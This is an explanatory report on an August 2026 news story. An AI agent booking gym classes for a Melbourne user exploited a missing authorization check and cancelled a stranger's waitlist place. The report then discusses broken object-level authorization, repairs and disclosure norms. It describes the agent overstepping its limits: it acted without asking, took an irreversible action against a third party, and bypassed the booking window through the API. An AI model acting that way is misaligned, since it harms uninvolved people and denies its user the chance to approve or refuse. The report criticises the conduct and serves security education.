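# The missing authorization check in an Australian gym booking system, exploited by an AI agent and made public in August 2026

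## What happened when the agent was asked to book a gym class?

In April 2026 an AI agent working for Andrew Bird, a technologist in Melbourne, cancelled a stranger's place on the waitlist for a gym class. Bird was using the agent to book classes and had asked it whether he could move up the list. He had not asked it to remove anyone. The cancellation went through because the gym's booking software did not check who had the right to cancel a place. The agent then found that it could not put the stranger back. The incident became widely known on 10 August 2026, when ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, reported it. Most of the known details come from that report, which many other outlets repeated. Some come from a post Bird had put on his employer's website and later deleted.

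The harm was slight: one gym member lost a place in a queue. Tidy (2026), in the BBC report *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*, described the incident as less than a serious cyber-attack. The timing helped the story spread, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed in the preceding weeks that their models had attacked other companies' systems during testing. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) contrasted those attacks with the everyday errand Bird's agent was running.

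### Bird, his agent and the booking system

Bird is head of AI at Affinda, a Melbourne company whose software reads business documents such as invoices, contracts and insurance claims. According to Affinda, the brothers Ben and Tim Toner founded the company and Tim is its chief executive, so Tidy was wrong to write that Bird "runs" an AI company. Bird did know much more about AI agents than most people who book gym classes, and some readers have doubted him because he works for a firm that sells AI.

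An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as using websites, to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question with text, an agent works in a loop. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes another step, until it treats the task as finished or stops to ask the user something. In *Desktop agents, not copilots, are the enterprise battleground for agentic AI*, an article for Affinda's website, Bird similarly defined agentic AI as software that pursues a goal by choosing and using its own tools and checking its progress, while a person oversees it only loosely. The limited supervision is most of the appeal, but it also means that a user may learn of a step only after the agent has taken it.

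The agent ran on OpenClaw, which Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, describes as an open-source agent tool that runs on the user's own device and works with several messaging platforms. The developer Peter Steinberger created it, and Durnas, in *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, recounts that it went through several names, including ClawdBot and Moltbot. It became very popular in early 2026 with people who wanted an agent to handle their personal admin. Bird was one of them. Tidy reported that he sent his agent instructions through WhatsApp and had used it to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants before the gym task.

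OpenClaw runs on an external language model, and Bird had connected his to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made that model generally available on 5 February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026). The exact version comes only from Bird, whose later-deleted post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, mentions "an agent running on Opus 4.6". Steinberger told *Information Age*, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), that the precise model was unspecified. Bird's post does not name OpenClaw, so the usual description of the set-up combines details from two accounts.

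A gym member sees a page or an app with a calendar and some buttons. The record of who has a place in which class is kept on a server that belongs to the booking service. When the member presses a button, the app sends the server a request through the application programming interface, or API, and the server changes the record and replies. Members seldom use the API directly, but a program can. A program that does so bypasses any limit that exists only on the page, so only the server's own checks can restrict it.

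A waitlist is the queue for a class that is already full. Ordinarily, when someone with a place drops out, the first person in the queue gets that place. For the fourth person to get in, four places must open up, or fewer if people ahead give up waiting.

### The exchange between Bird and the agent

Morning classes at Bird's gym fill up fast. In his post, he complained of "playing refresh roulette" with the booking page. According to ACS, he told ABC News that he had been sitting on the couch thinking "Gee, this is a chore", so he asked the agent to make the bookings.

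Minutes later the agent told Bird it had found a way to book him into classes several weeks ahead, well outside the booking window, the period before a class when the gym lets members reserve a place. This account comes from a passage of the ABC report reproduced in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). It is less clear whether the agent had already used the method. In Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), the agent reports bookings it has already made, and Tidy's version is similar. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, it offers Bird the option. In his post, Bird mentions only what the agent "could" do.

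The second stage began when Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, asked the agent if it was possible to move him to the top. He already knew that the agent could get around at least one of the gym's rules. According to Cyber Daily, the bookings outside the allowed window had made him suspicious.

In the reply that Schneier quotes, the agent wrote, "The API has zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations." It said it had just tested this on the person in first position, that the cancellation "actually went through", and that Bird had moved "from #4 to #3 already".

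Much of the later coverage got the arithmetic of the queue wrong. Three people were ahead of Bird. The agent removed the first of them, which moved Bird from fourth to third. The member who had been second gained the most, because they were now at the head of the queue. The agent would have had to remove two more people to put Bird first.

Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation. "Bad news – I can't add them back," it replied, according to Cyber Daily, which published the fullest version of the messages. The agent said the displaced member was gone from the waitlist and would "have to rejoin themselves, which would put them at the back". ACS reports that the agent supported this by going through several API requests and the permissions each one needed. The agent could remove another member but not add them back, likely because the software checked permissions when someone joined a waitlist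 but apparently not when someone left one, according to Men's Fitness.

The agent then apologised. It wrote that it was "sorry", that it would be more careful, that it would not touch other people's places again, and that in future it would test with a "dry-run approach rather than a live call". A dry run works out what a request would do without letting it take effect, while a live call changes the record. The agent had described the cancellation as a test, but it ran the test on a working booking system and so cancelled a real person's place. Even without a way to do a dry run, the agent could have avoided harm by telling Bird that it suspected a flaw and waiting for his answer.

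Bird then had the agent draft an email to the software provider about the flaw, and approved it before it went out. He told ABC News that he had not meant for anyone to lose a place. In remarks that Tidy repeats, he said it was "not the end of the world", though he took it as a warning to use the agent responsibly.

### What Bird asked for and what the agent chose

Before the cancellation, Bird had asked the agent to book classes and asked whether he could be moved to the top of the waitlist. The agent itself chose how to act on these requests. It looked for ways round the booking window, and it tested whether it could cancel other members' places by cancelling the waitlist entry of the person next in line for the class. Of the three people ahead of Bird, that person had the most to lose. Removing either of the others would have answered the same question and also moved Bird up one place.

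Some outlets reported the second request imprecisely. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says Bird asked the agent "to move him up a waitlist", which is an instruction, whereas in the ABC passage he asked if it was possible. The two are fairly close in meaning, because people often use "is it possible to" as a polite request, and an agent could understandably have read Bird's question that way. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, also treats the question as a request. It describes the removal as a method the user had not explicitly approved for achieving "the task the user requested".

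The removal goes beyond either reading. A person who asks to move up a queue may hope for a spare place, a priority rule or a cancellation that has yet to show on the page. Bird did not mention deleting anybody else's entry. His question was not entirely neutral towards the other members, since moving from fourth to first meant passing three people, and he put it to an agent that had just told him it could break the gym's rules. But he did not choose the means or get a chance to refuse them.

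The agent could easily have given him that chance, as it did with the email, when it sent him the draft and waited for his approval. It told him about the cancellation only afterwards, though that was the one step in the episode that nobody could reverse. Bird's article on desktop agents, which his later post mentions as a recent piece, recommends that deletions and "irreversible record updates" wait for human approval.

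Nothing in the published messages suggests that the agent tried to hide its actions. It told Bird what it had done and to whom, and when he asked it to reverse the action, it told him it couldn't. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," he wrote in the deleted post, adding that the agent wrote the email only because he told it to.

The detailed accounts agree that Bird did not tell the agent to remove anyone, but it is less certain whether he typed "can you", "could you" or "is it possible" in his decisive question. The Hacker News reports that ABC worked from chat logs and screenshots that Bird supplied. However, the published quotations are mostly from the agent's side of the conversation, and reporters have largely paraphrased Bird's question.

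### When it happened

The BBC reported that the incident happened in April 2026. Bird's post is consistent with that date, since he presented the gym bookings as recent and wrote the post the week Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) says Claude Mythos Preview was unveiled in April. If Bird named the model correctly, the incident could not have happened before Opus 4.6 was released in early February.

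The exact day of the bookings is unknown. *Incident 1642*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the date as 30 April. Bird's post doesn't date the bookings. He wrote it after they were made, in the week of the Mythos announcement, so 30 April would fit only if that announcement also came at the very end of the month. The date in the entry may just mean April.

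The wider public heard of it four months later. ABC's report of 10 August gave only Bird's first name. The BBC published his full name a day later, although his own post already included it. On 25 August, the security company Aikido reported on a laboratory recreation of the incident, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
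| 5 February | Anthropic makes Claude Opus 4.6 generally available | The Hacker News |
| April | The agent cancels the first person's waitlist place | Tidy |
| April, in the week of the Mythos announcement | Bird writes about the booking flaws for Affinda's website | Bird |
| 10 August | ABC News reports the incident and calls him "Andrew" | Cyber Daily |
| 11 August | The BBC publishes his full name; the Australian Signals Directorate issues its notice | Tidy, ASD |
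| 25 August | Aikido reports its laboratory recreation | TechRepublic |

### Errors in the coverage

The story spread quickly, along with several mistakes, including one about how far Bird got. The headline of Reed (2026), *Andrew Bird’s OpenClaw Booking Hack Reached No. 1 Waitlist Spot*, has him in first place, but according to the agent's own message he was third. The confusion may have arisen because Bird had asked about first place and the agent removed the person who held it.

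A more common mistake is to say that the agent got Bird a place in the class. The BBC's headline says the agent hacked the gym "to get its user a spot", which accurately describes the aim, but the article goes on to say that the agent succeeded. Dellinger (2026), in *An AI Hacked Into a Gym to Secure a Spot*, wrote that the agent had found a way to get Bird into full classes by kicking other people out. Tom's Hardware also reports that it ejected a participant from the class. In fact, the displaced member was also waiting, and the class stayed as full as before. News Radio KOTA correctly reports that the cancellation did not move Bird into the class or even to the head of the queue. Any places the agent secured for him beyond the booking window were a separate matter, and no identifiable person lost a spot because of them.

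Aikido's recreation has made confusion more likely here, because in two of its ten runs the agent did cancel another member's confirmed booking. Those members were fictitious and the gym was a test site. The seven-day booking window mentioned in articles about the recreation is also a feature of the test site, and doesn't show that Bird's gym had the same one.

Some accounts also have the wrong date. PBS placed the booking request in August, the month of the ABC report. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) put the incident a week before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had compromised three organisations. That disclosure came in July, about three months after Bird's agent cancelled the waitlist place. The error matters a little because it makes the gym incident look like part of a summer cluster. The incident came before the companies' disclosures, and Bird wrote about it before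 any of them had drawn attention to the subject.

The sources also disagree about how far ahead the agent could book, and this discrepancy is harder to settle. Cyber Daily, Men's Fitness and Dellinger say weeks, while Axios, Sharma, ACS and the BBC say months. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) says both. The inconsistency goes back to the ABC report. Its opening lines, quoted in the blog post *Get fit more quickly with AI!* (2026), describe the agent booking "months further in advance" than the gym allowed, but a later passage, included in Schneier's extract, says "several weeks in advance". Bird's post, the account written closest to the event, says "months outside the intended booking window".

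## What check was missing from the booking software?

The booking software let members book classes earlier than the gym allowed and let one member cancel another's place. Almost everything outsiders know about these two faults comes from the agent's messages to Bird.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when a member logs in with a password. The server then needs authorization to determine whether that person may perform a particular action on a particular record. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers from a software security nonprofit, warns that logged-in users are often not entitled to do everything the system could technically do for them.

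Both people at Bird's gym were ordinary members, unlike in the usual example, where an ordinary user tries to act as an administrator. Each had the right to manage only their own bookings. *CWE-639*, an entry in the US nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, uses the term "horizontal authorization" for preventing users with equal privileges from accessing each other's records. A server that checks only whether the requester is a member doesn't provide this protection, because everyone who books at the gym passes that check.

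Men's Fitness notes that the problem was not a stolen password. Bird had asked the agent to book for him, so it was presumably using his own account. The server could have identified him correctly and still failed to check what he was allowed to do.

MITRE's *CWE-862*, another entry in the catalogue, gives an example of the same mistake in a bulletin board's private messaging. The program checks that the user has logged in, then displays whichever message the user requests. It doesn't check that the message is addressed to that user, so any user can read anyone's messages. Adding that check fixes the flaw. The agent described a very similar flaw in the booking system, which let users cancel other people's waitlist entries.

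### The booking window and the cancellation

The booking window limits how far ahead a member can book. According to *AI Agent Independently Hacks Fitness Club Booking System*, an article on the news site it-daily, the limit apparently existed only on the website, and the API accepted dates further ahead. Members booking through the website would have found that the limit worked. OWASP accepts such checks in a page or app as a convenience, since they save people from choosing a date that will fail, but says the server must make the decision. The agent's success suggests that the server had no limit at all, though a wrongly set limit would have looked the same from outside.

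The booking software did not check whether a reservation belonged to the user cancelling it. PhoneArena, which reproduced part of the chat, reports that only the command for cancelling a reservation lacked an authorization check. The commands for creating a reservation and joining a waitlist both had one.

The software had an authorization check on new reservations, but such a check covers who is booking and for whom. Bird was booking for himself, so his request passed even though he was booking too early. Blocking early bookings required a separate check, which the server apparently did not apply.

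The agent could not undo the cancellation because putting the first person back meant creating an entry in someone else's name, and the server did check authorization for that. Even without that check, the new entry would normally have gone to the end of the queue, and somebody with the power to change the order would have had to move it to the front.

### An invented example

Suppose a gym opens bookings five days before each class. Thursday's class is full, with Mia first on the waitlist and Leo second. Both are ordinary members, and Dana works at the front desk. A server with the right checks would answer their requests as follows.

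| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who has not logged in cancels Mia's waitlist entry | Refuse | The server cannot tell who is making the request |
| Leo cancels his own waitlist entry | Accept | The entry is his |
| Leo cancels Mia's waitlist entry | Refuse | The server has identified Leo, but the entry is Mia's and he is not staff |
| Leo puts Mia on a waitlist | Refuse | A member may join only on his or her own behalf |
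| Leo books himself into a class three weeks away | Refuse | He is the right person, but the class is outside the booking window |
| Dana cancels Mia's waitlist entry at Mia's request | Accept | Dana's staff role at this gym covers cancellations |

The server at Bird's gym apparently handled two of these requests wrongly. It would have let Leo book three weeks ahead and cancel Mia's entry. If Leo had then tried to put Mia back, the server would have correctly refused the request.

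### The repair

The fix is for the server to check permission before every action on a record. The server compares the requester's identity, taken from the login, with the record's owner. It allows the action if they match or if the requester has a staff role that covers that action at that gym. Otherwise, it refuses and leaves the record unchanged.

The identity has to come from the login because a requester could put anything in the request. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, a summary on the site apisecurity.io, advises developers to use the identifiers stored with the login session instead of those the app sends. It also recommends identifiers that nobody can guess. OWASP considers such measures generally insufficient on their own, since a person who learns an identifier should still be unable to use it.

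Checking only users' roles would not have helped at Bird's gym, because both people on the waitlist were members. MITRE cautions that roles may not stop a user from attacking others with the same role. OWASP prefers rules that also consider a user's relationship to the record, such as letting only a post's author edit it. Where several gyms share a system, the staff role needs a similar limit, or an employee of one gym could cancel classes at another.

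Some companies put a gateway in front of their servers to filter requests. A gateway can easily turn away people who have not logged in, but to decide about Mia's entry it would also need data on who owns that entry, which is normally stored with the booking records. In *OWASP API Security Top 10*, Aw asked on a forum for users of one gateway product how to put the check there, and a co-leader of OWASP's API security project replied that developers should fix the flaw in the code.

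OWASP also recommends that software refuse any action that no rule explicitly allows. If a developer then forgets the rule for cancelling, members cannot cancel even their own bookings, and the gym will soon hear about it. In software that accepts by default, the same mistake lets anyone cancel any booking and can go unnoticed.

The booking window needs a separate fix. Each time the server receives a booking, it should compare the class date with its own clock and reject the booking if the class is too far ahead, regardless of what the page has already filtered out.

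### A test with two accounts

A developer can test for the cancellation fault with two invented members on a test copy of the system. The first member joins a waitlist. The developer then logs in as the second member and tries to cancel the first member's entry, which the server should refuse. The developer should also check that the first member still has the same place on the waitlist, because a server could report an error after it has already changed the record.

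Next, the first member cancels their own entry. This must succeed, because otherwise a server that refused every cancellation would pass the test. The developer repeats the test with a staff account, a staff account from a different gym and no login, and then does the same for every other action that changes a record. To test the booking window, the developer sends the server a date that the page would never offer.

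Such tests can run automatically whenever someone changes the software. OWASP says they catch the simpler faults but do not replace a skilled tester's examination. The fault at Bird's gym, as the agent described it, was one of the simpler ones.

### How the standard catalogues classify it

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives each type of software mistake a number. CWE-862, "missing authorization", covers software that performs no authorization check when someone tries to use a resource or carry out an action. CWE-639 covers software that lets one user reach another's record by changing the value that identifies the record. MITRE files CWE-639 under "incorrect authorization", which covers checks that exist but fail.

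The agent said the API had "zero" checks on cancelling other people's reservations, which suggests CWE-862. CWE-639 may also fit if the agent reached the stranger's entry by supplying its identifier, and MITRE prefers that more specific label where it applies. Only someone with access to the code could choose between them with confidence.

OWASP calls this kind of API fault "broken object level authorization", and the it-daily article reports that analysts compared the fault at Bird's gym to it. An "object" here is a single record, such as one booking. Many security specialists also use an older term, "insecure direct object reference". MITRE suspects that the older term describes part of what OWASP means, but says the relationship needs more research. The booking-window fault fits a separate MITRE category, CWE-602, which covers reliance on security checks in the user's own app or browser.

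### How common such faults are

Broken object level authorization came first in OWASP's lists of API risks in 2019 and 2023, according to Auth0, a company that sells login and permission software. In its newer list for web applications in general, OWASP (2025) puts broken access control first, a wider family of 40 weaknesses that includes CWE-639. Security companies and other contributors supplied test results for more than 2.8 million applications, and on average 3.73% of those tested had one or more of the 40. OWASP counted an application once for each weakness, however many times the weakness occurred in it.

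Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites that percentage alongside OWASP's statement that 100% of the applications tested had some form of broken access control. The two figures cannot both be the share of applications with the problem. The lower one may be an average across the 40 individual weaknesses, in which case the share of applications with at least one of them would be higher. OWASP's ranking considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage follows, as well as how often it occurs. Cryptographic failures came fourth, although they were slightly more frequent, at 3.80%.

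MITRE counts published vulnerabilities instead of tested applications. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), missing authorization is fourth, up from ninth the year before, and CWE-639 is 24th, up from 30th. The ranking draws on 39,080 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, known as CVE records, from June 2024 to June 2025. As MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains, each weakness gets one score for how often it was the root cause and another for the average severity of the resulting vulnerabilities. MITRE rescales both so that the lowest value in the data is 0 and the highest is 1, then calculates:

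danger score = frequency × severity × 100

A weakness that is very common but nearly harmless therefore scores low, as does a devastating one that hardly ever occurs.

The climb from ninth to fourth does not prove that developers got worse at authorization, because MITRE changed its method in 2025. It stopped folding many specific weaknesses into a simplified set of 130. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) says the change probably greatly reduced the counts for several broad categories, which would help others move up. Hosted services are also likely to be scarce in the data, because when a company repairs a flaw on its own server, its customers have nothing to install, and often nobody files a CVE record.

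The evidence on actual attacks is mixed. None of the vulnerabilities that MITRE counted under CWE-862 or CWE-639 appeared in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, compared with 20 for one common type of command injection. Yet according to *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026), a CISA review published in August 2026 lists broken access control among a few recurring errors that account for a disproportionate share of real exploitation. Both findings can be true because the review uses a broader category and covers a longer period. The review also found that 41.5% of entries in the exploited catalogue belong to types that have been in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019, but that figure includes very different mistakes, such as memory errors.

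Database totals from 2026 give a rough idea of how common these weaknesses are. GCVE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, whose newest entry dates from 1 June 2026, lists 5,432 vulnerabilities under CWE-639, and CVELogic's *CWE-862* lists 8,145 under CWE-862. Both totals cover all years, and GCVE's may include duplicates because it combines several sources.

### Why developers miss it

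Ordinary use does not reveal the fault. MITRE's entry for CWE-639 describes a program that shows each user a list of their own invoices and retrieves whichever one they select. Users who choose from the list get the right invoice, but the developer has not considered that somebody might request an invoice that is not on it. The equivalent in a booking app is a cancel button that appears only beside the member's own classes. Testing that button would not show whether the server checks that a booking belongs to the member cancelling it.

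OWASP rates the flaw widespread and easy to exploit in *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, the Japanese translation of its description. It explains that API servers usually do not keep full track of what the user's app is doing, and rely on identifiers sent by the app to decide which record to open. Each action that accepts an identifier therefore needs its own check, and developers who add the checks one by one can leave records exposed by forgetting a single check. According to MITRE, the flaw can also arise when a company adapts a single-user program, which had no need to check who owned a record, so that many people can share it.

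*OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022), a research paper on preventing the flaw, calls it "a symptom of sloppy programming". It also criticises the standard format for describing APIs for not following the principle of giving each user only the access they need. According to Zorz's summary, CISA blames the culture of software companies when explaining why such old and avoidable mistakes persist.

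Automated tools are of limited help in finding a missing check. A tool that reads source code can recognise common ways of writing a check, but it has trouble with a company's custom rules and cannot easily tell a forgotten check from an action meant to be open to everyone. MITRE rates the effectiveness of this method as "limited" for CWE-862. It rates it as "high" for CWE-639, perhaps because a tool can trace an identifier from the user's request to the database, whereas a missing check leaves no code to trace.

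One can only guess why cancelling in particular went unprotected at Bird's gym. When a member books, the software probably has to look up their account anyway to check that the membership is valid, but a cancellation needs no such lookup. A developer thinking about abuse might also worry about people taking places they should not have and overlook the possibility of someone cancelling another person's booking.

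### What remains unknown about the fault

Nobody has published how many gyms used the software. If the provider ran several gyms on the same system, a missing check on the server probably affected them all, though each gym might have had its own booking rules. The AI Incident Database lists gym members and users of online booking systems among those harmed, but does not include the number of gyms or how long the check was missing. The gap may have existed since the first version of the software, or an update may have introduced it shortly before Bird's agent came across it in April.

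It is also unclear whether the fault let the agent cancel confirmed bookings as well as waitlist entries. The agent wrote about reservations in general, but the only one it reported cancelling was a waitlist entry. Aikido's recreation cannot settle this, because Aikido built the faults into its own test site.

Other people may have exploited the missing check before Bird's agent did. A member who lost a waitlist place this way would probably have noticed only that their name was gone, and might have blamed the app or their own memory. If the provider's logs recorded both who requested each cancellation and who owned the place, it could look for cases where the two didn't match. OWASP warns that poor logging of this kind can leave violations undetected or impossible to trace to a particular person.

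## How was the flaw reported, and what did the software provider say?

Bird reported the flaw by email. The software provider's only known public response is that it does not discuss specific security matters, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has fixed the flaw.

### The email

When the agent could not restore the displaced member's place, Bird asked it to write a "responsible disclosure" email, which privately tells a company about a flaw so that it can be fixed. Fox News reports that the agent drafted the email and sent it to Bird for approval, and Men's Fitness reports that he approved it before it went out.

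The outlets disagree about who received the email. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* (Jungco, 2026) and most others name the software provider, but Tidy wrote that Bird asked the agent to alert "the gym owners". The provider is more likely, since several outlets that relay the ABC report name it, but the email could have gone to both. Only the provider could change the software, while the gym's staff could probably have put the displaced member back at the front of the queue. Because the class was due later that week, a phone call to the front desk might have helped that member more than a security report.

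No published account dates the email. Bird mentioned it in a blog post that he apparently wrote in April and later deleted. Tidy also dates the cancellation to April. If both dates are right, the agent wrote the email that month, and the provider had had it for 102 to 131 days when ABC published its report on 10 August.

The text of the email is also unpublished. Men's Fitness reports only that it explained the vulnerability. It is unclear whether the email covered the early bookings as well as the cancellation, and Bird has not said publicly whether it told the provider that the agent had already removed a real person. That detail would have been the most urgent. With the class name and the time of the cancellation, the provider could have looked for the entry in its records and asked the gym to restore it.

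### The replies to journalists

ABC asked the provider for comment. According to Men's Fitness, the company replied that it did not discuss specific security matters, a phrase that Cyber Daily puts in quotation marks. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the software's developer did not respond. This is probably a loose description of the same answer, because the other outlets agree that the company replied but declined to give details.

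In this answer, the provider did not confirm that the flaw existed or even that Bird's email had reached the right person. Nor did it say whether it had investigated the report, or started or finished a repair. The provider may have told Bird more in private, but no published account mentions a reply to him.

Anthropic did not respond to ABC or to Kurt Knutsson, who covered the story for Fox News as "CyberGuy". The company could have explained why its model tested a suspected flaw on a stranger and said whether it had looked into the case, though it could not have repaired the booking software.

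As of early December 2026, no later statement from the provider, repair announcement, security advisory or notice to gym members has surfaced in connection with the case. The provider and the gym are still unnamed. The provider could still have repaired the flaw and told its customers without anyone outside connecting the notice with Bird's agent.

### How coordinated disclosure normally works

Coordinated disclosure gives a company time to repair a flaw before potential attackers learn about it. The main international standard for it is ISO/IEC 29147, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition, ISO (2018), has been due for revision since September 2025, and ISO (2020) is the European version of the same text. The standard uses "reporter" for whoever notifies a company of a possible flaw and "vendor"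 for whoever is responsible for repairing it. Reporters need no qualifications and can be amateurs or ordinary users, so Bird was a reporter under the standard.

The process begins when the vendor decides how it will receive reports and publishes a policy, before there is anything to report. The only item ISO requires in every such policy is a preferred means of contact. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, recommends a "security.txt" file in its guide *Vulnerability disclosure programs explained* (2022, last updated December 2024). The file is a short text in a standard place on a company's website that tells people where to send reports.

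The reporter then describes the flaw to the vendor privately, and the vendor acknowledges the report. The guide advises companies to thank the reporter, pass the report to the people responsible for the product, ask politely for any more information they need, and avoid pressing the reporter to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Next, the vendor checks that the flaw is real and works on a repair. Both sides normally keep the details private during this period, which the standard calls an embargo. The Australian Signals Directorate tells companies they need not promise a date or share much technical detail with the reporter, but should stay in touch and send updates if the work takes time. When the repair is ready, the vendor tells the reporter, who can often check that it works.

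Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that explains the flaw to the people it may have affected. Under the Australian guide, the advisory should at least describe the flaw, how much harm it could do and what needs to happen next, in language that non-technical readers can follow. The vendor and the reporter usually agree on the publication date. The Australian Department of Health's *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, for example, promises to tell reporters about the repair and agree on a publication date with them.

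If a vendor does not answer, the reporter can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that handles communication between the parties. In its *Guidelines for software development* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate offers to act as an independent coordinator when direct contact fails or the reporter would rather avoid it, perhaps for fear of legal trouble. On its reporting page, the agency asks for reports of high-impact flaws that may affect many users, and of flaws in the systems of big businesses or government bodies. It might therefore accept a report about a booking system that serves hundreds of gyms, but probably not about one that serves a handful.

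Disclosure deadlines vary, and the ISO standard treats a timeline as an optional part of a vendor's policy. In Australia, for example, CI-ISAC is an organisation that shares information about cyber threats. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 14 days to acknowledge a report and sets publication at 60 to 90 days, even if the vendor never replies. The published advisory names the product and the type of flaw but leaves out working attack code.

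Most of these disclosure practices are voluntary for a private company. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, Australia made disclosure programs mandatory for its federal government bodies in July 2025, but that requirement does not cover a company that sells booking software to gyms. In July 2026, American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies issued joint guidance, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). This guidance is relevant to such a company because it applies to online service providers as well as makers of software that customers install, as Sivesind reported in *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).

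### How Bird's report compares

Bird got the most important step right by reporting the flaw privately, apparently to the company that could fix it, even though this meant admitting what his own agent had done. He also read the message before it was sent, a sensible precaution when an agent describes a fault in software it can access only from the outside.

Before the email, the agent tested the flaw on a real member who had not agreed to it, without first telling Bird, the gym or the provider. Disclosure policies commonly forbid such tests. The Department of Health's policy, which covers only the department's own systems and those of related agencies, excludes any attempt "to modify or destroy data". Such tests can cause harm, and this one did the only known harm to another member.

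Bird did not choose that test, but he already knew about the booking-window fault when he asked the agent about the waitlist. A cautious person would have reported that fault first. As far as the published accounts show, Bird asked for the email only after the cancellation.

His blog post is harder to judge. It described the booking flaws in April, at most weeks after the email, and nobody has said whether the provider had agreed to this or finished a repair. The post did not identify the software, so it gave attackers much less to work with than an ordinary advisory would have.

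The provider may have acknowledged the report, confirmed the flaw and repaired it within a day. Outsiders can judge only the last step, publication, where the provider fell short of the norm. For an email sent in April, a 90-day window would have closed by 29 July at the latest. CI-ISAC's limits don't bind Bird or the provider, but they indicate how long a reporter might reasonably wait.

### The Wodify disclosure of 2021

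An older case involving gym software is much better documented. In August 2021 the security consultancy Bishop Fox published an advisory about Wodify, a gym management system popular with CrossFit gyms. More than 5,000 gyms used it, according to The Daily Swig's *Personal trainers urged to exercise caution over alleged security flaws*.

One of the three flaws closely resembled the one Bird's agent described. It let any logged-in user read and change other people's workout records at any gym that used the system. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken over a gym administrator's account and redirected members' payments, a much greater harm than a lost place in a queue. Bishop Fox's advisory includes a timeline of its dealings with the company.

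| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Bishop Fox discovers the flaws |
| 12 February | It contacts Wodify |
| 23 February | Wodify confirms that it has received the email |
| 13 March | Bishop Fox writes again, but Wodify does not acknowledge the flaws |
| 5 April | Bishop Fox contacts Wodify's chief executive |
| 6 April | The chief executive acknowledges the flaws and introduces the head of technology |
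| 12 April | Bishop Fox explains the flaws at a meeting |
| 19 April | Wodify promises a repair within 90 days of its second acknowledgement |
| 30 April | Wodify expects the new version within four weeks |
| 12 May | Wodify sets the release for 11 June |
| 15 June | Wodify postpones it to 26 June |
| 29 June | Bishop Fox asks for news and gets none |
| 2 July | Bishop Fox reminds Wodify of the approaching deadline |
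| 13 July | Wodify postpones the release to 5 August, in its last message |
| 21 July | Bishop Fox moves its own publication date to 13 August |
| 6 August | Bishop Fox tells Wodify that it will go ahead |
| 13 August | Bishop Fox publishes, with no confirmed repair |

According to Bishop Fox's timeline, Wodify took 11 days to confirm that it had received the email and 53 days to acknowledge the flaws, which it did only after Bishop Fox wrote to the chief executive. Dardan Prebreza, who led the research, told The Daily Swig that it had been "very difficult to get in touch with them". The Daily Swig asked Wodify for comment but had received no answer when it published its article.

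Bishop Fox was more careful in its test than Bird's agent was. To show that it could change someone else's record, it used the account of a consenting collaborator, and it removed the code it had inserted after taking a screenshot. It was less careful about reading data, which intrudes on strangers but does not change their records. The advisory describes retrieving several users' workout results and does not mention their consent.

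Publishing Bishop Fox's advisory also carried a risk, because it included enough technical detail to help someone repeat the attack and Wodify had not confirmed a repair. CI-ISAC's policy would have kept the working code out. But the advisory also named the product and urged Wodify's customers to contact the company, so gym owners knew to ask about the flaw. In the Australian case, gym owners cannot tell whether the story concerns the software they use.

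The public silence of Bird's provider does not necessarily mean that it did nothing. In 2021, the public knew nothing about Wodify's flaws for six months, while the company confirmed them, met the researchers and set several release dates for a fix. Something similar could have happened in Australia after April. Even a private promise of a repair would be weak evidence that the provider fixed the flaw, since Wodify made several such promises and missed its dates.

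### Reasons for and against the provider's silence

A company has good reason to say little about a flaw until it is fixed. Confirming that members can cancel each other's places would invite people to try it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the same reason for coordination on its reporting page, explaining that the delay limits harm by giving vendors more time to deal with a flaw.

The refusal to comment offered limited protection, because the agent's description of the missing check was in the news and a curious gym member could have looked for it at their own gym. The main obstacle for an attacker was not knowing which software to try, so the provider could have said quite a lot through ABC without being named.

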